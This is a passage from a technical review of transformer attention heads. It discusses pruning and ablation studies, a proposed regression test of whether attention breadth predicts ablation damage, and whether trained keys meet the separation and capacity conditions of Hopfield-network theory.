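where L is the loss, E is the average over inputs and o is the head's full output for an input. It estimates the effect of zeroing from how the loss responds to a very small reduction in the output. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, Michel and colleagues could prune 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss. Performance then fell sharply.

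The gradient score becomes unreliable when few heads remain. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) instead learned importance scores through training. With 24 heads left, its model stayed above 70% accuracy on the same language task, while pruning by the gradient score gave less than 50%. Which heads appear expendable therefore depends on the ranking method and on how many heads have already been removed.

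### Confident heads and pruning with retraining

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing regime as a predictor in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They defined a head's confidence as its largest attention weight, averaged over queries and excluding the end-of-sentence symbol. A confident head usually concentrates on one token, as in single-pattern retrieval. They compared confidence with each head's relevance, which estimates how much the head contributes to the translation model's top prediction by tracing that prediction back through the network.

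Confidence and relevance agreed reasonably well. Heads that attended to a neighbouring word were among the most confident and the most relevant, with average maximum weights above 0.8. The clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had a low maximum weight and tended to attend to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, when a sentence's rarest word was outside the 500 most common, this head gave that word its largest weight 66% of the time. The head spread its attention but still selected tokens by content, so neither the breadth of its attention nor its layer would have predicted its importance.

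Voita and colleagues then pruned heads while retraining the model. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate and added a penalty for every open gate, so the model learned which heads to switch off. They kept the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed heads. On an English-to-Russian task, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. On subtitles, a model with four encoder heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. Heads that attended to neighbouring or grammatically related words tended to be pruned last.

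These results favour narrow heads, but they don't show that narrowness is the reason. The surviving heads also had recognisable functions, and the remaining encoder heads could change during retraining. The experiment also can't establish how many heads the original model used, since retraining can make one head do what several did before.

The effect of removing a head may depend more on whether it is redundant than on how broadly it attends. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) examined a simplified model in which heads must detect F hidden features. If the model had H heads, about H − F of them could be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. With ordinary softmax attention, heads that do not focus on the relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones. The model can do without such a head whether its attention is broad or narrow.

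### Uniform attention in single layers of BERT

*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) replaced BERT-base's attention with uniform attention in one layer at a time and measured how well a linear model could predict brain activity from the resulting token vectors. The recordings came from eight people in an fMRI scanner who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, one word every half second.

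With contexts of up to 25 words, uniform attention improved predictions when used in a shallow layer and worsened them when used in a deep layer. The models with altered shallow layers also did better on grammar tests. This agrees with the layer pattern that Ramsauer and colleagues found, although they used a different measure of success.

The result concerns layers rather than regimes, because every head in the altered layer became uniform, including any narrow ones. BERT's early layers do contain some narrow heads. The contexts were also much shorter than the 512 tokens used to define BERT-base's classes. An average over 10 words gives each word a tenth of the weight, so it preserves far more about individual words than an average over a full-length input.

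### Constant attention compared with deletion

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence that replacing attention differs from deleting a head, in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* They ran a model on many texts, averaged each head's attention matrix entry by entry, and used the average as a fixed matrix for every new input. They kept the pretrained model frozen and trained a small classifier on top for each task. They tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on six language tasks.

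Replacing half of the attention matrices made little or no difference in nearly all cases. Replacing all of them reduced performance by 8% on average, relative to the original. The table gives the scores for RoBERTa-base when every head received the same treatment. CoLA tests grammatical acceptability, SST-2 sentiment and MNLI logical inference. The last two tasks in the table are labeling names and labeling parts of speech.

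| Attention | CoLA | SST-2 | MNLI | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average pattern | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Zeroed | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Replacing the heads' attention with fixed average patterns lowered the score on the name task by 3 points, while zeroing the heads lowered it by 35. The heads therefore mattered, but most of their contribution did not require choosing tokens separately for each input. On CoLA, even the average patterns lowered the score by a third of its original value. This does not fit the paper's statement that no drop exceeded 20%.

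Many of the heads that could be replaced with a fixed attention pattern may have been narrow, so their replaceability is not evidence of global averaging. About 90% of the constant matrices had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the classification or separator tokens. Hassid and colleagues also moved the separators to fixed positions, so a constant matrix could reproduce attention to them.

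Averaging can also change a head's regime. Suppose a head always puts its full weight on one token, but the position of that token varies with content among 20 positions. If the positions are equally common, the average matrix spreads the weight evenly over all 20, so k rises from 1 to 18. A previous-token head keeps k = 1 after averaging. How well the replacement works depends on how consistent the attended position is, which k does not measure.

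To choose which heads to replace first, Hassid and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

B = λA + (1 − λ)C

A is the ordinary attention matrix and C is the constant one. Each head learned its own λ, and a low value meant the head could rely mainly on C. On MNLI, replacing the heads with the lowest λ worked better than replacing heads in layer order (from either end) or at random. A head's depth is therefore not enough to predict how well it tolerates a constant pattern. Comparing λ with k for the same heads would show whether regime improves the prediction, but the paper does not make this comparison.

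The effect also depends on the task. When the models had to predict masked words, replacing all attention raised log perplexity by 1 to 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.7 to 4.5 if the logarithm is natural. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are less adaptable on the task they were pretrained on. As support, they cite ELECTRA, which was pretrained on a different task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started with a much worse log perplexity, 3.51 rather than about 2, so it had less room to get worse.

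### Inactive heads in current language models

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compares ways to find heads that a model can do without on a particular input. The study covers 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

They scored every head by six measures:

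- the average attention weight on the first token
- the average entropy of the attention weights
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gave six more scores. For each score, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set a threshold and zeroed the heads that passed it. They did this separately for every input, so a head could be inactive on one question and active on the next. They then looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping a model's accuracy within 1% of the original.

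The table shows this share, averaged over the 14 models, for three multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU covers 57 subjects, WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge.

| Benchmark | First-token weight (%) | Best of the other scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| WinoGrande | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| PIQA | 10.0 | 21.4 |

The last column takes the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen from the same results, so it has an advantage over any single score. But one score, the average output length relative to the layer, found the most removable heads in 8 of the 14 models on MMLU. Over all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the best score measured the length of outputs or values 34 times and first-token weight 8 times. Entropy, the score closest to a measure of regime, was never the best.

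Attention weights and output length also select different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, each score selected about 10% of the heads. Every score other than first-token weight and its layer-adjusted version had a precision below 0.19 in identifying the heads with high first-token weight, compared with about 0.10 for random selection.

First-token weight did particularly badly in OLMo 2. In the instruction-tuned model on MMLU, it identified only 1.5% of heads as removable, compared with 19.5% for output length. This is partly because OLMo 2 often uses a second token as a sink. In a related comparison, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set thresholds that would select 15% of this model's heads, and on MMLU the threshold for first-token weight was only 0.077. A head with 8% of its attention on the first token is hardly attending to a sink, so this failure is little evidence about heads that do.

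Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used their entropy score to look only for narrow attention. They deliberately left out very broad heads because these are common in early layers, which tend to be important. The 12% figure therefore does not show whether global-averaging heads are expendable.

A head's output length is related to its regime. If the values have equal length ‖v‖ and unrelated directions, the output has a length of about ‖v‖/√R. An even average over 512 tokens is then about 4% as long as one value, because the values largely cancel. A head that attends to a single token returns that token's value at full length, but the output is still small if the token is a sink with a short value. Small outputs can therefore occur at either end of the range of k. This may explain why output length predicts better than entropy, which cannot distinguish a narrow head that returns a word from one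 that returns almost nothing.

The results apply to one pass through the model per question. When a model generates long text, an error from a wrongly zeroed head can affect everything that follows. The best version of the method also saves no computation, since it has to calculate a head's output before deciding whether to discard it.

### Adding entropy to gradient importance

A recent pruning method treats narrow attention as a reason to keep a head. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, combine the gradient score of Michel and colleagues with entropy:

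HIES_h = α Î_h + (1 − α)(1 − Ĥ_h)

Î_h and Ĥ_h are the head's gradient importance and average attention entropy, each rescaled so that the lowest value among the heads is 0 and the highest is 1. The method removes the heads with the lowest HIES first. Compared with removing heads by gradient importance alone, it improved model quality by up to 15.2% and stability by up to 2.04 times.

Choi and colleagues developed the score after examining BERT at the point where gradient-based pruning makes accuracy collapse. On a sentiment task, some heads removed at that point had concentrated on words that revealed the sentiment, while some retained heads attended to uninformative words. The researchers argue that gradient importance misses this difference because it depends on a head's output, not on how the head distributes its attention.

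However, the effect of zeroing a head also depends only on its output. If two heads in a layer add the same vectors to the model on every input, removing either one has the same effect, even if their attention patterns differ. Entropy can therefore improve the prediction only by correcting errors in the gradient estimate or by capturing something about how heads work in combination. That may be useful when pruning many heads, but it is not evidence that attention breadth has an effect of its own.

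The formula can also lead the method to keep a useless head. Suppose a sink head has zero importance and the lowest entropy, while a broad head has an importance of 0.4 and the highest entropy. Their scores are 1 − α and 0.4α, so the method removes the broad head first whenever α is below 0.71. Choi and colleagues tune α separately for each task and level of compression, which can limit such mistakes. This tuning also favours HIES in the comparison, because values of α close to 1 nearly reproduce the gradient score.

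The paper's theoretical arguments are weaker than its measurements. One gives an upper limit on how much worse a pruned model does on new data than on its training data. This limit rises more when pruning removes low-entropy heads, but a higher limit does not mean the actual gap is larger. The paper also argues that the gradients of importance and entropy are at right angles on average, but this relies on the assumption that closely related quantities are uncorrelated.

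Choi and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign that a head is valuable, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues test it as a sign that a head is inactive. Sinks may explain the disagreement. When Voita and colleagues excluded the end-of-sentence symbol, the token most likely to act as a sink in their model, they found that narrow heads tended to be relevant.

### A test that would isolate regime

No published study appears to have measured how well k predicts ablation damage among heads in the same layer with the same output length and sink weight, so it is unknown how much regime adds to those predictors. It probably adds little when heads are zeroed, because output length predicted the damage much better than entropy did. Evidence from BERT's first layers supports regime as a predictor when heads are replaced by an average, but it cannot separate the effect of regime from that of depth.

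A regression over individual heads could separate them. For each intervention, one would fit

D_h = a_layer + b₁K_h + b₂ log S_h + b₃F_h + b₄K_hF_h + error

D_h is the rise in loss after intervening on head h. The term a_layer gives each layer its own baseline, so the regression compares heads within the same layer. K_h is the median of k divided by the number of visible tokens, calculated without sinks. S_h is the average length of the head's contribution after the output matrix, and F_h is the average weight on sinks. The coefficient b₄ allows breadth to matter less when a sink receives most of the weight.

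The interventions should include zeroing, mean replacement, equal weights, the average attention pattern, and removal followed by a fixed amount of retraining. Mean replacement is especially needed because the studies above only zeroed heads, changed their attention or retrained the model. If the regime view is right, b₁ should be near zero for zeroing and clearly negative for equal weights, meaning that equal weights do less damage in broader heads. For the average pattern, a measure of how consistently the head attends to the same positions should predict the damage better than K_h does.

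Broad attention can shrink a head's output because the values it averages partly cancel. Holding output size S_h constant removes this effect, so one should report b₁ with and without this control. One should also compare K_h with a simpler predictor, the distance between the head's original and replaced outputs, because equal weights change a broad head's output little almost by definition. Regime is useful only if it predicts damage that this distance does not, or predicts damage about as well with less computation.

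BERT-base has only 12 heads per layer, and some layers contain few heads of a given class, so the test would need several models, ideally including versions of the same model trained from different random seeds. Separate texts should be used to measure k and damage, and the fitted equation should predict results for models left out of the fit. To deal with redundancy, one could also remove groups of heads. If removing ten broad heads does less damage than removing ten narrow ones from the same layers, with the same output sizes and sink weights, regime has predictive value that single-head tests could miss.

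## Whether real keys meet the theory's separation and capacity conditions

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a continuous Hopfield network can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with their dimension, and can retrieve a pattern in one update with exponentially small error. These results apply to an attention head only if its keys are far enough apart and each query is close enough to the key it retrieves.

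### Separation and the three theorems

In symbols, the separation of pattern x_i is

Δ_i = x_iᵀx_i − max_{j≠i} x_iᵀx_j

If all patterns have length M, a pattern's separation is M²(1 − cos α), where α is the angle to the nearest other pattern, or equivalently half the squared distance to that pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues count a pattern as stored if a sphere around it contains a single fixed point to which every state in the sphere converges, and the spheres of different patterns do not overlap.

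Theorem 3 concerns capacity. It assumes that the patterns point in random directions and all have the same length M. With a failure probability p, the number of patterns the memory can store is at least

√p · c^((d−1)/4)

where c is the solution of c(a + ln c) = b, with

a = [2/(d − 1)] · [1 + ln(2βpM²)] and b = 2βM² / [5(d − 1)]

The theorem applies only if the result is at least 2.

Theorem 4 concerns retrieval in one update. Let r be the distance from the pattern to the query or to the fixed point, whichever is larger. One update multiplies the query's distance from the fixed point by at most

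2βN(N − 1)M² exp(−β(Δ_i − 2rM))

Theorem 5 limits the error. After one update, the distance between the new state and the pattern is at most

2(N − 1)M exp(−β(Δ_i − 2rM))

If r is no more than 1/(2βM), the term with r contributes at most a factor of e, so both the new state and the fixed point lie within 2e(N − 1)M exp(−βΔ_i) of the pattern. Theorems 4 and 5 do not require random patterns, but they are useful only when the query is already close to the pattern it should retrieve.

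### The retrieval bounds for a BERT-base head

For a BERT-base head (β = 1/8) with 512 keys, Theorem 5 guarantees an error of at most 1% of the key's length if

2e × 511 × exp(−Δ/8) ≤ 0.01

which gives Δ ≥ 100. If all other keys are at right angles to the retrieved one, Δ = M², so the keys need a length of 10. If the nearest key has a cosine similarity of 0.8, Δ is only 0.2M² and the length has to be 22. The number of keys matters much less. With 131,072 keys and the same β, the required Δ rises from 100 to 145.

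The condition on the query is much harder to meet. For keys of length 10, the query has to lie within 1/(2βM) = 0.4 of the key, which limits the angle between them to about 2.3°. Longer keys make the condition stricter, since the permitted distance falls to 0.2 at length 20.

Keys of length 10 are also slightly too short for the other guarantees. The 1% figure applies only if there is a fixed point near the key, and the condition that guarantees one requires a length of at least 11.3. The table gives the length that each guarantee requires for 512 keys. Where the query's position matters, the query is at the maximum permitted distance.

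| Guarantee | Other keys at right angles | Nearest key at cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of at most 1% | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| A fixed point close to the key | 11.3 | 26.6 |
| One update moves the state closer to the fixed point | 11.7 | 27.4 |
| One update reduces the distance at least 100-fold | 13.2 | 30.7 |

A head can retrieve well without meeting any of these conditions. For example, if the keys have length 10, the other keys are at right angles to the retrieved key, and the query equals that key, then the key gets 99.8% of the weight. The error is between 0.19% and 0.27%, about a quarter of the bound. The bound in Theorem 4 is far looser. It allows one update to increase the distance 66-fold, whereas an update near the key shrinks small distances to between 2% and 5% of their size.

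The query's length can also make the bounds useless. If the query is twice the key, the scaled scores are 25 for that key and 0 for the rest, so retrieval is sharper than before. But the query is a distance of 10 from the key, and Theorem 5 bounds the error only by about 2.7 billion. Trained heads can have such mismatches because they compute queries and keys separately.

### The margin between the best and second-best key

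A more useful quantity for a trained head is the margin, the gap between a query's two highest scores:

m = β(qᵀx₁ − qᵀx₂)

Here x₁ is the key with the highest score and x₂ the runner-up. If the query equals x₁, the margin is βΔ₁. If the query is a distance r from x₁, the margin is at least β(Δ₁ − 2rM), which has the same form as the exponent in Theorems 4 and 5. The theorems assume the worst possible direction for the difference between query and key. Measuring the margin removes the need for that assumption, and the total weight on all keys except x₁ is then at most

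(N − 1)e^(−m)

This holds for keys of any length and for queries far from every key.

For 512 keys, a margin of at least 8.4 guarantees a state size of k = 1, and a margin below 2.2 rules it out. Between these values, k depends on the other keys' scores. At a margin of 3, for example, the best key gets 95% of the weight and k = 1 if the remaining 510 keys have very low scores, but it gets only 3.8% and k = 459 if they all tie with the runner-up.

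Comparing the best key with all the others together removes this ambiguity. Let

G = s₁ − log Σ_{j>1} exp(s_j)

where the s_j are the scaled scores. The best key's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−G)), so k = 1 exactly when G is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. In the two examples, G is about 3 and −3.2. Earlier, the same expression with the sign reversed described how far a query's output escapes an attention sink.

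A similar calculation applies to groups of keys. If the 16th highest score exceeds the 17th by at least 5.6, the top 16 of 512 keys receive at least 90% of the weight. The query is then in the class IV range, though the group need not be a metastable state.

### How many keys the capacity theorem guarantees

The table evaluates Theorem 3 for random keys with 64 entries, β = 1/8 and a failure probability of 0.1%.

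| Key length | Keys guaranteed |
|---|---|
| below 19 | no guarantee |
| 24 | 8 |
| 30 | 48 |
| 38 | 535 |

A BERT-base head would therefore need keys with a norm of 38 for the guarantee to cover a full-length input. Random keys whose entries have variance 1 have a norm of only about 8. Accepting a 10% probability of failure hardly helps, as it raises the number of keys covered at a norm of 24 from 8 to 14.

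The capacity bound grows exponentially, but it is small in the examples Ramsauer and colleagues give, which use β = 1. The formula guarantees 7 patterns of length about 13 in 20 dimensions, and about 11 patterns of length about 8.6 in 75 dimensions. Standard attention would use a smaller β at both dimensions.

Much of the gap between 8 and 38 arises because the proof uses simpler but looser estimates of the angles to reach a general formula. In 64 dimensions, there is a 99.9% probability that no two of 512 random directions have a cosine similarity above about 0.63. Putting this value into the condition for separate fixed points gives a length of about 19, half of what Theorem 3 requires.

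A companion theorem in the appendix has a more serious problem. It concludes that a memory can store 4^(d−1) patterns if their positions can be chosen, and its proof places that many patterns at least 90° apart. But in d dimensions, no more than 2d vectors can all be at least 90° apart. For d = 64, the limit is 128, but the proof needs 4⁶³. Theorem 3 doesn't depend on this step, because it uses a separate result about the smallest angle between random directions.

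### Sharper capacity results

Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated when retrieval fails for random patterns. They start with the state at one pattern and compare that pattern's contribution to the energy with the combined contribution of all the others. In very high dimensions, if the pattern's own contribution is larger, the energy has a minimum at that state and one update retrieves the pattern. If the combined contribution of the others is larger, the minimum disappears.

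Lucibello and Mézard find the combined term using the random energy model from statistical physics, which describes sums of exponentials of many independent random numbers. In the low-β regime, a very large number of patterns contribute to the sum, while in the high-β regime the few most similar patterns dominate it. Their thresholds agreed reasonably well with simulations extrapolated to infinite dimension. They also plotted the bound of Ramsauer and colleagues, which is rigorous but gives a lower capacity.

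For the scaled dot products that transformers use, their threshold is especially simple. Retrieval succeeds when

βM² > ln N

With 512 keys and β = 1/8, this gives a length of 7.1, compared with 38 from Theorem 3. The two lengths are not quite comparable. The 7.1 comes from a threshold that is exact only in the limit of infinite dimension, where the weight on the retrieved key jumps from 0 to 1. In 64 dimensions the weight rises gradually, and at length 7.1 it is slightly under a half. Random keys need a length of about 8.5 for the retrieved key to get 90% of the weight when the query equals it.

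Under the formula, the scaling in standard attention also slows the growth of capacity. With β = 1/√d and key entries of a fixed typical size, βM² grows with √d, so capacity is exponential in √d rather than d. Theorem 3 has the same form under this scaling, but for large d its exponent is a tenth as large.

Capacity also depends on how much the patterns vary in length. Patterns of equal length have no upper limit on capacity, because a large enough constant β can separate any number of them. If the entries are Gaussian, the lengths differ and longer patterns can overwhelm shorter ones. The capacity for a typical pattern then stops growing at exp(d/2), however large β becomes.

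Lucibello and Mézard also estimated how far a starting state can be from a pattern. Their formula for Gaussian patterns gives an angle of about 53° for 512 keys of length 10 and a query of the same length. The angle has to be below about 39° for the correct key to get 90% of the weight. Both are far larger than the 2.3° from Theorem 5. Longer vectors increase the angle, up to a limit of about 64° where another key is likely to match the query better, while in Theorem 5 longer keys reduce the angle. However, the larger angles apply to random starting states, whereas the theorem covers every state within its permitted distance.

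*Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (Levien and GrandPre, 2026) extended this analysis to training. In its task, a model receives a set of vectors and a single label that depends on the highest-scoring vector in the set. The model learns the sharpness of a softmax and a direction that acts like a fixed query. As the dimension grows, the softmax weight on the relevant vector tends to 1 if that vector's score exceeds the combined noise from the others, and to 0 otherwise.

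If training starts on the wrong side of this boundary, the gradient no longer depends on how well the learned direction matches the target, so it can change the sharpness but cannot turn the direction towards the correct vector. Simulations with 150 dimensions and 1,808 vectors per set showed the predicted plateau in the loss. Training also changes the keys in a real head, so the result does not transfer directly, but it suggests that a positive margin can be a condition for learning to retrieve as well as a result of it.

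### Retrieval noise

Retrieval can also succeed in a weaker sense, when the output mostly reflects one value even though the attention weights are spread out. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*. They assumed the keys and values are independent Gaussian vectors and the query equals one of the keys. The signal is that key's value, and the noise is the weighted sum of the other values.

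For linear attention, which uses the dot products directly without exponentials, the ratio of noise to signal is about N/d_k. It compares squared lengths. For softmax attention with scores divided by τ, it is about

N / exp[2(τ − 1)d_k/τ²]

With 512 keys, d_k = 64 and τ = 8, the ratio is 8 for linear attention and 0.0004 for softmax attention, so the softmax noise is about 2% as long as the signal. With 131,072 tokens, the softmax ratio rises to 0.11, but doubling the key dimension and using the corresponding τ lowers it to 0.00014.

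In this example, k is again a poor guide to what the head returns. The correct key has a scaled score of about 8, and the other keys' scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the correct key gets 78% of the weight. Reaching 90% takes about 100 keys, which puts the query in the class II range even though the output is almost a pure copy of one value. The noise from the other values is larger if real values share a direction.

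According to Zhong and colleagues, lowering τ improves retrieval as long as τ stays above 1. But (τ − 1)/τ² peaks at τ = 2, so under their formula, lowering τ further makes retrieval worse. At τ = 1, the formula gives a noise ratio of N, as if retrieval had failed completely. At low τ, the average noise depends on extremely rare keys that match the query very well. A typical set of 512 keys contains none of them, so the formula overstates the noise. This doesn't affect the result at τ = 8.

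### Addressing capacity

The results so far concern how many keys a head can separate within one input. A head must also use one fixed pair of query and key matrices to produce the right margins across all the inputs it might receive. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) studies how many relations between tokens those matrices can encode.

Adler represents the relations as a directed graph. Each item in a vocabulary is a node, and an arrow from one item to another means that the first should attend to the second. Given any selection of items, the attention layer has to find all the arrows between them. The resource is the total key dimension D_K, the number of heads times the dimension of each head's keys. For m items and m′ arrows, Adler proves that D_K must grow at least in proportion to

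(m′/d_model) · log(m²/m′)

where d_model is the length of the token vectors.

The matrices can create a margin by giving each target a random key with entries of +1 or −1 and giving every item that should attend to it the same vector as its query. With 64 entries, the correct score before scaling is 64, while the others are typically within about 8 of zero, so a threshold of 32 almost always separates them. After scaling, the scores are like those in the Gaussian example, and a softmax over 512 keys would again give the target only about 78% of the weight. Adler's construction for softmax attention therefore needs an additional logarithmic factor in D_K to suppress the other keys.

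That construction gives every item its own dimension in the token vectors. Real vocabularies are much larger than d_model, so the vectors overlap and each relation adds noise to the others. Adler shows that dividing the same D_K among several smaller heads reduces this interference, even if every item has only one target. In single-layer experiments, performance rose sharply once D_K reached the predicted range. Using several heads still helped in a full transformer block with fixed token vectors from GPT-2.

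In the simpler version of the model, which takes the highest score from any head, the smallest sufficient D_K was about m′ log m / d_model. This is about 400 for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens with one target each and BERT-base's 768-dimensional vectors, using the natural logarithm. BERT-base has a D_K of 768 in each layer. The comparison is rough because language involves many more relations than one per word, and a real layer must also process position and context.

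Adler considers it ill-posed to measure this capacity by probing large trained models, because many relations share the same dimensions, heads behave differently in different contexts, and attention weights need not reflect a relation's causal importance. Separation and margins are easier to measure because they require only the queries and keys from each input, but separation is difficult to interpret.

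### Why key geometry alone is ambiguous

Heads with the same output can have keys of different lengths. If all of a head's keys are multiplied by 10 and its queries are divided by 10, every score stays the same, so the attention weights and margins do too, but every Δ becomes 100 times as large. A head that fails the condition on Δ can therefore meet it after this rescaling. But the queries would then be much shorter than the keys, so the condition that a query lie close to its key would usually fail.

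Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the weights either, since it shifts all of a query's scores equally. But it can change Δ a lot. The keys (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both have a separation of 2. Adding (5, 0) turns them into (6, 0) and (4, 0), with separations of 12 and −8. The second key can no longer be retrieved in the Hopfield sense, although every query divides its attention between the keys as before.

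Cosine similarities are just as ambiguous. Suppose keys have independent entries of variance 1, except for one outlier dimension in which every key has the value 20. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.86, so they look almost identical. But the outlier adds the same 400 to every dot product, so it cancels out of Δ, which barely changes. The bounds still become stricter, because the outlier raises the length of the keys from 8 to about 21.5.

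Effective rank, the number of dimensions over which the keys actually vary, affects separation more directly. In 64 dimensions, the closest of 511 random keys to a given key has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. If the keys vary in only 16 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.66, which raises the key length needed for Δ = 100 from about 12 to 17.

Researchers who compare Δ across heads therefore need a convention, such as subtracting the mean key and rescaling the vectors so that queries and keys have the same typical length. This leaves the attention weights unchanged but defines a different Hopfield memory with different fixed points. The margin needs no such convention because it depends only on the scores.

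### Evidence from trained models

Attention weights partly constrain the geometry of trained heads. Random scores put a head in class IV only if their standard deviation is above about 3.1. For 64-dimensional queries and keys with unrelated directions, this requires lengths of about 14. BERT's class IV heads must therefore have longer vectors than the usual random ones, queries that align with particular keys, or both. The attention weights alone are not enough to tell which.

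In the study with 100,000-token contexts, 256 keys received more total attention than the other 97,696 in most heads, excluding the first token and the most recent ones. The exponentiated scores of those 256 keys must therefore be on average at least 380 times as large as the others', a difference of about 5.9 in scaled score. These heads separate some keys from the rest for a given query, but the measurement doesn't show whether the selected keys resemble one another, as the keys in a metastable state must.

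Fu and colleagues observed that queries cluster around the first token's key, far from the other keys. This is the clearest match with the theory's picture of a query near its key. But it also means that queries do not generally lie among the keys of the words they might be used to find, contrary to what Theorems 4 and 5 assume.

In *Beyond Scaling Laws* (2024), Niu and colleagues modelled transformer blocks as Hopfield networks that search for the nearest memorised pattern. They found that nearest neighbours among GPT-2 Medium's last-layer outputs were about 20 apart on average. They estimated the radius around each pattern as half that distance, 10, while their theory predicted 7.74. These measurements have limited relevance here because they used last-layer outputs rather than attention keys.

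If those vectors all had the same length, a distance of 20 would correspond to a separation of 200, twice what the 1% bound requires in a BERT-base head. But last-layer outputs are not keys, and the projection that produces a head's keys can remove differences between token vectors. Also, the closest pairs limit retrieval, and they may be much closer together than the average pair.

Later theory often assumes separation. The main result in a newer version of *Beyond Scaling Laws* is about memorising well-separated patterns. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (Kawata and Suzuki, 2026) proves that a small transformer can learn to select the relevant document from a mixture and make a prediction from it. The proof assumes that the vectors identifying any two documents are at least 90° apart and that there are no more documents than dimensions, so with 64 dimensions the result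 would cover at most 64 documents. Individual tokens do not have to be this far apart, and the separation between documents is assumed rather than measured in real text.

None of the studies of BERT, GPT-style models and vision transformers described so far compares Δ or the margin with k for the same heads. Comparing k with the margin would be partly circular, because k is computed from the same scores and G determines by definition whether k = 1. Comparing k with Δ would be more informative, because Δ depends only on the keys. If the keys' separation explains a head's regime, queries whose best key has a large Δ should have a small k, even when sinks are removed. If k depends on the query's length and direction instead, Δ would predict k poorly, even in heads that reliably select one key.
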